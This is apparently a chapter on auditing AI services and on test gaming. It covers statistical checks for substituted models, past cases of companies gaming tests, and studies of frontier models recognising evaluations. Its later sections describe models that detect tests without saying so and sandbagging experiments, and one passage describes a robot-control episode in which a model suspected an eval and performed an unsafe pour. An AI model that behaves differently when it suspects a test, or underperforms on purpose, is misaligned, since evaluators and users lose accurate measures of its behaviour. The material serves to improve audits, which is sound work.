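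Testers can investigate such differences with accounts that pose as particular kinds of user. Suppose the provider of the health chatbot promises extra protection for teenagers. The regulator could open two new accounts, with stated ages of 15 and 35, and use both to ask the chatbot the same questions about extreme dieting on the same day. Repeating this with several pairs of accounts would help separate the effect of age from ordinary variation in the replies.

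The result would still depend on how the provider decides who is a teenager. If it uses the stated birthday, an account posing as a teenager's gets the teenage version. If it estimates age from writing style and habits, a 40-year-old civil servant typing formal questions during office hours may get the adult version. The regulator would then record a failure to protect teenagers, even though the provider had correctly identified the tester as an adult. The tester may also breach the provider's terms of service by giving a false age.

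Deliberate differences are harder to find. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that advertises an expensive model but serves a cheaper one. The provider recognises likely audit questions, for example because they match a published benchmark, and sends only those to the expensive model. The auditor then correctly measures a model that few customers receive.

### A statistical test for substituted models

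Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues gave several models a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama, and this often misled the questioner. Even without such an instruction, the models usually identified their family correctly but not their size.

A better method compares large numbers of replies, because language models choose words partly at random and two different replies may come from the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts repeatedly to the service under test and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

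They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the tested set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose two replies from the reference copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reply from the reference copy and a reply from the service also match in 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4.

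To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor can mix all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. The auditor repeats this a thousand times and flags the service if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An honest service then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

The power of the test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The changes they tried included watermarks (hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written) and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but its power could fall to about 75% when both models came from the Llama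 family.

In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the version Meta had released. False alarms would explain only one or two of these, so some customers were not getting exactly the model that Meta published. This doesn't prove fraud, since a company might have implemented a setting incorrectly.

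### What the test can miss

Cai and colleagues obtained much weaker results for some smaller models. When they compared quantised versions with the originals, the test's power stayed below 20% and was often close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service by mistake. Text classifiers were also only about 50% accurate at distinguishing quantised models from the originals. Testers therefore can't assume that the 77.4% figure applies to every model, and a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

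A provider can also make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it sends a share s of requests to a cheaper model, the distance shrinks to s² times what it would be under complete substitution, or 4% when s = 0.2. Chance variation in the measured distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the auditor would need around 25 times as many to keep about the same statistical power, or 250 replies per prompt instead of ten.

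So many repeated prompts would make the audit conspicuous. Gao and colleagues' prompts would also stand out, because they asked the model to continue fragments of Wikipedia articles in several languages and output nothing else. A provider could easily reserve the genuine model for requests like these. The method works with any prompts, so an auditor can use more ordinary questions, but has to estimate the method's statistical power again for each new set.

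Some services also report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word in its reply. These give the auditor far more information than the words alone, and Cai and colleagues consider them a stronger check. But four of the eleven services they surveyed in March 2025 did not provide them. A provider that recognises an audit can also return the genuine model's reply and log probabilities. Special hardware could certify which model is running, but only if the provider installs it.

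The biggest obstacle with a closed commercial model is that only the provider has a reference copy, whereas anyone can download and run Llama. An auditor can compare this month's replies with last month's, which may reveal an update but can't establish which version the provider promised.

The health-chatbot regulator can compare its test accounts with its volunteers' accounts, as it did with the canaries, so it doesn't need a reference copy. It can use the statistical test to judge whether two sets of differently worded replies differ by more than chance, but this takes hundreds of replies from each group of accounts. The volunteers should open new accounts, because their usual ones may get personalised answers.

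Even a clear match would cover only the text of replies to the chosen questions. The test could miss a provider that substitutes a cheaper model only when users ask about chest pain, and it would not show whether the crisis banner had appeared.

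## Recorded cases of gaming, and what disqualification did

Evaluators, journalists or courts have established that companies in various industries gamed tests. Some recognised a test and behaved better during it. Others gave the tester a special version of the product or made more attempts than the rules allowed.

### Companies that recognised the test

Regulators used to approve cars by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, where each car followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers, so carmakers knew in advance what the test would look like. Volkswagen fitted about eleven million diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The controls did much less in ordinary driving.

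Measurements outside the laboratory exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The council had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly five to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator found that the recall hardly reduced emissions. The company confessed in September 2015, sixteen months after the study appeared, when American regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models.

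Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a larger sum to buy back cars and compensate owners. Two employees went to prison there. Also in 2017, the European Union began adding road measurements to its approval tests. Volkswagen's software could not easily have distinguished these road tests from ordinary driving, because the route and traffic vary.

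Meta's case in Japan, which Godinot and colleagues use to motivate their hidden audit, ended differently. According to the Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff repeatedly ran the searches regulators were likely to make in its ad library and deleted the scam ads, until they went four days in a row without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule Meta feared, which would have required it to verify every advertiser's identity.

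Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from Facebook and Instagram. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. He is right that the deletions did some good, but they also made the search useless for measuring how many scam ads remained. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 100 of them. Deleting those 100 removes a tenth of the scams, but the regulators now find none. The documents also describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's account.

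Nobody penalised Meta for this. It adopted the method for other countries and compiled lists of terms that regulators there might search for. It had a large incentive, because it estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion in 2024.

Taiwan got a different response by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta verified its advertisers there. This fits the deterrence condition for a large enough penalty. It helped that Taiwan penalised a missing identity check, which an official can establish for a single ad, rather than relying on how many scams a search happened to find.

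### A special version for the tester

To cheat, Volkswagen had to make its cars detect when they were being tested, because testers and customers drove the same model. A company that supplies the product for testing can cheat by sending a different version from the one it sells.

Three laboratories that rate antivirus software, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, tested products by the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Computerworld reports that they got the software from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. Most antivirus tests use a product's default settings, since most customers never change them. In a joint statement, the laboratories said that every version Qihoo submitted had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. As far as they could determine, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite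 settings, which the laboratories' data suggested would protect them considerably less well.

The laboratories compared the submitted versions with those available to users, and after several requests Qihoo confirmed that the default engines differed. All three laboratories revoked the awards they had given Qihoo in 2015. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and stopped taking part in their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if Qihoo meant that the laboratories and users had the same program with different settings. But the settings determined which engine protected the user, so the laboratories had good reason to void the results.

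Qihoo also accused two rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The laboratories found suspicious markers in both companies' products containing the names of test laboratories. But they found no evidence that the markers gave either product a significant advantage, and both companies had good explanations for them. A tester that disqualified products because of the markers alone would have punished at least one company on weak evidence.

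The laboratories did revoke Tencent's awards within days, but for a different reason. According to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015), Tencent had tuned its product to score well on speed tests, in ways that barely helped users and might have weakened their protection. The tuning was in every recent public version, so checking that testers and customers get the same product would not have exposed it.

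Qihoo was soon winning awards again. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, a list of the company's results, has a gap between December 2014 and August 2015, when AV-TEST certified a Qihoo product again and named the engines in the entry. In October 2017 AV-TEST scored the default version separately from the version with two outside engines. The default version got 1 point out of 6 for protection and no certificate, while the other got 4 points and passed. Customers could now see how much the settings mattered, which the earlier awards had hidden.

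A similar problem arose ten years later on Chatbot Arena, an AI leaderboard also called LMArena and now Arena. Users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025 an entry from Meta's Llama 4 family took second place, behind a Google model. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users took it for the version Meta had released. They noticed the difference when they tried the released model, which wrote shorter replies without the entry's emojis.

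Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the votes with the replies, so anyone could compare them. It also tested the released model, which ranked below several older rivals, according to AINews. Meta said it often tries out several variants and had optimised this one for conversation.

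Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name, so this deception, if it was one, was less serious than Qihoo's. The site said Meta had interpreted its policy differently from what it expected, and it changed the policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a provider that wants a leaderboard score before public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

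### More attempts than the rules allow

A company can also improve its score without changing its product, by entering many times and keeping the best result. ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs identify objects in photographs, ran a server that scored entries on images whose labels the contestants never saw. Each score revealed a little about the hidden labels, so the organisers limited how often a team could use the server. ImageNet (2015) quoted the rule from the server's page in its first notice about the case: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

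A team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, according to the organisers' second notice, ImageNet (2015). The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. The organisers said extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar programs and guide its research with the test images instead of the training images. They noticed the pattern in May 2015, told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to enter for twelve months.

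The team's leader, Ren Wu, first apologised for a mistake. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reports that after Baidu dismissed him, he denied breaking any rule. According to the blog Zbigatron, he argued that "you" in the submission rule meant each person, so a team of five could make ten submissions a week. That would allow about 240 over the whole period, more than the 200 the organisers counted. But the team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March, and Wu's reading would have allowed only 20 even if those days fell across two weeks. It also doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts.

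However, the rule was badly worded. In a memo to staff, Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, conceded "some ambiguity" in how it applied. He wrote that Wu had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that some of them thought multiple accounts were acceptable because they had heard other organisations used them. Baidu set up a panel of senior scientists for engineers to consult, and warned that those who failed to report concerns could lose their jobs even if a supervisor had given the order.

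Chatbot Arena has no such limit. Providers may test several unreleased models under false names before choosing which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They argue that this practice inflates scores and that only a few favoured companies knew about it. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it.

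The two sides also disagree about how much a provider gains. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is only noise. That is correct, but a provider that keeps its best score is choosing the luckiest noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score among identical copies will be too high by the following amounts on average:

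| Identical copies entered | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

More votes make each score more precise and so reduce the overstatement. Arena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation. One passage gives about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 from twenty. Arena is right to discount these figures, because they depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

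But new votes remove only the advantage that came from luck. If the variants really differ, the provider will choose the one that Arena's voters like best and keep that advantage however many people vote. Arena regards this as a service, because a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. But the Llama 4 episode suggests that long, chatty replies can win votes, and a model chosen for winning votes is not necessarily better at anything else.

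Arena now marks a previously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release, which addresses lucky scores from the earlier testing. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and cap the number a provider can test at once, for example at three. Arena has not adopted these proposals, which would limit providers' ability to pick their best-scoring variant.

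### Rules with the penalty written in

The organisers of these contests mostly chose a penalty after discovering the problem, whereas American law on clinical laboratories set one in advance. Clinical laboratories, like forensic ones, must regularly analyse declared proficiency samples, and the obvious way to game the test is to send a sample to a better laboratory and report its answer. The old regulation, *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, forbade this and stated that a laboratory that did it intentionally "will" lose its certificate for at least a year. The owner and operator also could not run any other laboratory for two years.

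The law clearly banned laboratories from referring proficiency samples to other laboratories, but some broke the ban without trying to gain anything. Laboratories also had to handle proficiency samples along with their normal patient samples. Some routinely send a patient's sample elsewhere when the first result needs confirmation, so a technician who treated a proficiency sample exactly like a patient's could break the ban.

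In 2012 Ohio State University's medical centre told the regulator that it had accidentally referred some proficiency samples. According to The Dark Report (2012), the regulator replied that, unless the centre appealed, it would revoke the laboratory's licence and its approval to receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Other laboratories could conclude that it was safer not to report a mistake. An automatic penalty this severe can therefore make gaming harder to detect, because it discourages people from reporting gaming they notice in their own organisation.

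The *Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012* (U.S. Congress, 2012) softened the law that December. Dark Daily (2012) describes it as relief for laboratories that had referred a sample inadvertently. The regulation now says that a laboratory "may" lose its certificate (CustomsMobile). It also makes an exception for a first referral that followed the laboratory's written procedures for patient samples, which the regulator treats as improper but not intentional. G2 Intelligence reports that the regulator also proposed revoking certificates only in the worst cases, such as when a laboratory reports another's results as its own, and suspending or limiting them in some others.

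The same conflict could arise in testing a chatbot that normally searches the web before answering patients, because a rule against outside help would penalize it for working as it usually does. A regulator would need to say beforehand which kinds of help count as cheating, such as finding the test's answer sheet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies less on penalties in its face recognition tests because developers have fewer opportunities to game the tests. Developers send NIST a program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs they never see, so they cannot alter individual answers, have a person step in, or study the test images. NIST also limits how long the program may take, and its rules have allowed each developer one new submission every four months. At that rate, a developer could have made at most two submissions in the 24 weeks in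 which Baidu's team made 200 to ImageNet.

These rules do not stop a developer from submitting a prototype it never sells, so NIST's results may not apply to the product a police force buys. The rules also require the developer to hand over the program, which for a frontier model would mean giving the evaluator a copy of the model.

### Penalties on results and penalties on companies

The penalties differed mainly in whether they fell on a test result or on the company and its staff.

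| Case | Effect on the result or approval | Effect on the company or its staff | Clear rule beforehand? | How the accused could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Regulators held back approval of new diesels | Fines, buybacks, prison sentences | Yes, US law banned such software | In court, but the company pleaded guilty |
| Meta's ad library | None | None | No known rule against it | Nothing to contest |
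| Qihoo 360 | Laboratories revoked its 2015 awards | None from the laboratories | Yes, according to AV-Comparatives | By replying to the laboratories and the press |
| Baidu | Organisers called its results not comparable | Request to stay out for a year; Baidu dismissed the team leader | A limit, but arguably unclear for teams | By replying to the organisers |
| Meta's Llama 4 entry | Arena tested and ranked the released model | None | Not clear enough, so Arena changed it | By public statement |
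| Clinical laboratories | Varies | Loss of certificate for at least a year, formerly automatic | Yes | Before an appeals board |

Testers voided results quickly and needed little proof. The antivirus laboratories had to show only that the tested settings differed from the usual ones, and Arena did not have to establish what Meta had intended. AV-Comparatives also said that a vendor, which it had not yet named, had breached its testing agreement. Evaluators of frontier models now use a milder penalty, voiding single runs in which a model cheated.

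Punishing a company takes longer and requires power over it. ImageNet could only ask Baidu to stay away. The antivirus laboratories could revoke their awards, but they had no further penalty to impose once Qihoo left their tests. The operator of a voluntary test cannot impose a penalty worse than losing the benefits of the test. American regulators could punish Volkswagen much more severely because it needed their approval to sell cars in the United States.

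Penalties can also fall on the wrong person. Baidu's junior engineers made the submissions and their team leader gave the order, but the organisers' request affected the company. Ng wrote in his memo that no other image-recognition team at Baidu was involved in the work. Even so, the organisers had reason to worry that new entries from anywhere in Baidu could build on the tainted results.

Only the clinical laboratories had a standing body to hear appeals, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board within the US health department, although Volkswagen could have gone to trial. The Board noted that the old law required the regulator to revoke the certificate of any laboratory that had intentionally referred a sample. A laboratory could therefore dispute whether it had done so, but not whether the penalty was proportionate. Companies accused by private testers could dispute both the finding and the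 penalty, but only by persuading the testers that had accused them.

An accused company can defend itself better if the evidence is public. Arena's 2,000 published votes let outsiders judge whether the experimental model wrote differently. ImageNet published charts of when the accounts made submissions, and the dates and totals are enough to check Wu's defence.

### Only the caught cases are on record

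These cases show how companies game tests but not how often. Five known cases suggest about ten in total if evaluators catch half of all gaming, or about 500 if they catch 1%. The cases alone don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

The cases that were caught are also likely to be the crude ones. A team that used two accounts instead of 30 might never have attracted ImageNet's attention. A car that emitted 1.5 times the legal limit on the road would have looked like an ordinary car climbing a steep hill. Meta's searches came to light only because Reuters obtained internal documents, and a company that put less in writing might have left no trace.

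For the same reason, the cases are weak evidence of whether disqualification deters other companies. Qihoo returned to AV-TEST's list and passed under clearer labels, but its rivals may have become more honest, more careful to hide their gaming, or neither. Finding out would require comparing them with similar companies that had never faced a penalty, and no such comparison exists.

Gaming may have been more common than the recorded cases suggest. Baidu's engineers had heard rumours of other organisations with several ImageNet accounts. The antivirus laboratories found Tencent's tuning within days of turning to their speed tests, and CIO reports that both Tencent and Qihoo had been among the top six in AV-TEST's results that March. Cheating helps a product reach the top six, though, so two in six is not an estimate of the share of antivirus companies that cheated. To estimate that share,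 the laboratories would have had to investigate a random sample of all the products they tested, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did with the pollution audits.

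## Experiments on whether frontier models recognise a test

A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes both exam questions and ordinary requests. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to write software that recognised a laboratory test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined Olmo, a family of models whose developer also publishes unfinished versions. These models already distinguished tests from real chats internally before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Keeping a test secret from the provider may therefore not be enough to meet the first condition, that the test-taker cannot recognise the case.

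### Asking a model to sort transcripts

Researchers usually measure recognition by giving a model transcripts from both tests and ordinary use and asking whether each comes from a test. They word the question in several ways and score each transcript by the fraction of answers that are "test". They then use these scores to calculate the AUROC, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of transcript (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

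Needham and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to measure whether frontier models recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine frontier models in the Needham study reached AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools such as a command line.

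Li and colleagues put together a newer collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. The ordinary ones include coding sessions that programmers had published and chats that users had shared. Each model did the agentic tests itself, so that it would judge its own behaviour and not an older model's. The researchers also chose up to five of twenty questions separately for each model, because wordings that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. They tested twelve models:

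| Developer | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four developers of open models | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model in each closed family scored highest, but this is only modest evidence of a trend. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so the jump from 0.76 to 0.88 could be due to size as much as to age, and the Google comparison includes only two models.

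The lower scores are also less impressive than they look. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones, so a rule that ignored the transcripts' content and simply labelled every chat a test and every agentic session ordinary use would score 0.60.

An evaluator can't work out from an AUROC alone how many tests a model will recognise, because that also depends on how readily the model suspects a test. Under a standard bell-curve assumption about the scores, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 recognises 28% of tests if it mistakes 1% of ordinary conversations for tests, 67% if it mistakes 10%, and 96% if it mistakes half. The last case is plausible, since the average score was about 0.5 when Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions. So q, the share of cases a model fails to recognise, remains unknown even for models with a published AUROC.

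### Judging the author instead of the test

The six models in that experiment judged real users' sessions with each of the six. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use. Which model wrote the session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have accounted for none because every session was genuine.

Li and colleagues traced most of this to writing style. They cut each session down to the user's first message and the model's first reply, then had each judge replace that reply with its own. The original author's share of the variance fell from 2.8% to 1.0%.

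A study that compares a new model's test transcripts with ordinary conversations by other models therefore partly measures differences in style. In this collection, mixing transcripts from different models made recognition look weaker than it was. Li and colleagues corrected for this in the six closed frontier models, whose AUROCs rose by 0.03 to 0.07. The table shows the uncorrected figures.

### What gives a test away

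GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gave each of thirteen benchmarks an average score above 0.83. On two of them, all three models answered "test" to every question about every transcript. Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and probes how another behaves, had the lowest average. Its scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to 0.97 for Gemini.

The answer also depends on what the model is asked. GPT-5.4's answers almost never gave measuring a model as the motive behind the programming tasks in SWE-bench, but they nearly always described the tasks as coming from a test. Both answers are reasonable because the tasks are real software problems that someone turned into a benchmark.

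In one office task, the instructions asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and added, "We will also grade your final message." Opus and Gemini treated this sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical and said that real work also gets reviewed. An evaluator could have removed this cue by deleting the sentence.

Some models react to little more than format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On chat transcripts, 24 of them beat chance at telling tests from real use, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which tests and real requests each appeared both in benchmark format and in casual language. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, which had been treating anything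 that looked like a benchmark question as a test, dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This is encouraging for covert testers, because such a model would probably not recognise a script in casual language as a test. But the study did not include the large closed models, which did much better in Li's tests and may use subtler clues.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

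Developers often monitor awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This misses any test that the model recognises without comment. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, and also counted how often they had said so unprompted. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the results:

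| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model noticed fewer tests. However, the first row doesn't show how often either model noticed during the test, because the question may have prompted the model to look for clues it had ignored while working.

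*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a similar mismatch in six open models. On questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no hint that it recognised a test. The researchers also used each model's internal activations to score how test-like each question looked. These scores hardly predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlations were below 0.19, and most were no better than those from a randomly chosen internal measure.

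### Does a model that suspects a test behave better?

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it had an incentive to score below 50%. OpenAI includes the results in the model's system card, which describes how the model was tested. GPT-5.5 got 99.6% of the answers right despite the incentive. But 52% of the transcripts with the incentive contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, and in some it called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive, no transcripts contained such signs.

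GPT-5.5 showed no clear signs of suspicion in 48% of transcripts. Even if all its wrong answers were in that group, it got at least 99% of the group right. It therefore behaved just as well when it voiced no suspicion, so there is only limited support for the view that it behaved well because it recognised the test. It could still have recognised the test without saying so.

The gap between 52% and 0% is more troubling for test design. The incentive made the test recognisable, but an evaluator can't delete it like a sentence about grading, because without it the test would no longer measure sandbagging.

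A model can also recognise a test without knowing what it measures. Forkast, a trade publication, reports on another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, apparently of OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 70% of the transcripts, the model was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring and chose a strategy that didn't suit the test.

Other studies have looked for the effect more directly. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed such remarks. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this had at most small effects on the models' answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on harmful advice and measured how their behaviour changed. The change was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests.

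Several studies, however, find that models look safer when they mention a test. *SayDo* (2026), which has models control a simulated robot, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the most blatant hazards may make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion didn't always help. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in "a simulated eval" and that refusing might be correct, but guessed that the evaluator probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

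Even taken at face value, the gap would distort the result only slightly if suspicion were rare. With suspicion in 19% of episodes, the average in the study's single-turn tests, DeepSeek's measured rate would be about 36% instead of 39%. If DeepSeek suspected every test, its measured rate would be 24%, far below the rate users would see.

I don't think the result of Knecht and colleagues proves that recognising a test is harmless. They changed the model's remark that it was being tested without changing its recognition, and deleting that remark may have no effect if the model has already recognised the test.

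### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers use a technique called steering to change recognition itself. They measure the average difference between a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing) when a prompt contains "You are talking to a real user" and when it contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then add this difference to the activations or subtract it from them while the model works.

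Steering changes behaviour, but not always in the direction that gaming would predict. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was given 200 harmful requests. Steering the model towards "real user" lowered its rate of harmful replies by up to 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "evaluator" raised the rate by a similar amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. A model that was gaming the test would have given fewer harmful replies when steered towards "evaluator".

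The same study got a similarly ambiguous result with plain wording. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the reply and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Since both statements reduced compliance, the drop under grading isn't good evidence that the models were adjusting their behaviour to suit a grader.

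Steering can also affect behaviour through mechanisms unrelated to awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual units whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested, then held 5,000 of these units at their usual level. Across several models and benchmarks, this cut the share of transcripts containing remarks about tests from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less.

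In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell as well. This does not prove that the model had refused because it suspected a test, since refusals also fell in transcripts with no remarks about a test, and the text of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the overall drop. Many of the units also contributed directly to refusing. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while preserving that contribution, refusals fell only about half as much, though the remarks stayed rare.

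Perhaps half or a little less of the effect remains unexplained, and recognition might account for some of it. Earlier steering experiments that did not make this separation probably overstated the effect of awareness on safety. Recognition may change how frontier models behave, but there is no dependable estimate of how much.

### Making the case more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. An evaluator then has to measure whether this has worked.

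*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real sessions between users and AI agents and continues them as tests. A judge compares each continued session with an entirely real one and chooses the more realistic. The judge also makes this comparison for the original session, without the continuation. If a session is chosen as more realistic in half of its comparisons before the continuation and a fifth afterwards, the continuation has added something artificial. The researchers included misbehaviour in some of the real sessions used for comparison, because otherwise the judge could have treated any misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

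Developers can also compare test results with ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the Beam model mentions being tested, in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The comparison is useful because models sometimes suspect real users of testing them. However, the report acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

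Models may be less likely to suspect a test in longer interactions. In *SayDo*, they voiced suspicion in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which they kept receiving camera images and controlling the robot. The source of a cue may also matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), models treated the interaction as a test in 2.7% of cases when a cue about the preferred answer came from the user, and in 0.9% when it came through a tool. Both comparisons count only what the models wrote in their reasoning.

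Realistic tests are harder to build when the model can act on other computers, because a safe test needs simulated websites and services. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two things a model might notice. A model that realises a website is simulated may take risks it would avoid on a real one, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also realise that someone is testing its alignment and behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is.

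Most of the models in that study considered, in more than half of their runs, whether services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated, and many did both at different points in the same run. Counting every doubt as recognition would therefore overstate how well these models understood their situation.

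### Rebuilding tests from real conversations

A tester can reuse what real users wrote instead of imitating them. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025), at OpenAI, proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply, and having the model under test write a replacement. Everything before that reply is genuine, so the tester doesn't have to invent a plausible patient or customer.

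OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.5. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that the full context of each conversation is difficult to reproduce.

The method leaves a trace because the older model wrote the earlier replies, so GPT-5.5 reads a conversation in which "its" previous turns are in the older model's style. Li and colleagues tested whether rewriting more of the conversation removes this trace. Each model regenerated up to nine of the final messages and then judged the result. The identity of the original author still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance in the scores, and this share did not decline steadily as the models rewrote more.

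This finding means that a conversation's original author still influences how test-like it looks, but it does not show that models can tell a rebuilt conversation from a live one. Some of the trace also lies outside the assistant's replies. Even after Li and colleagues replaced the first reply entirely, the tasks that users had brought to different models still differed.

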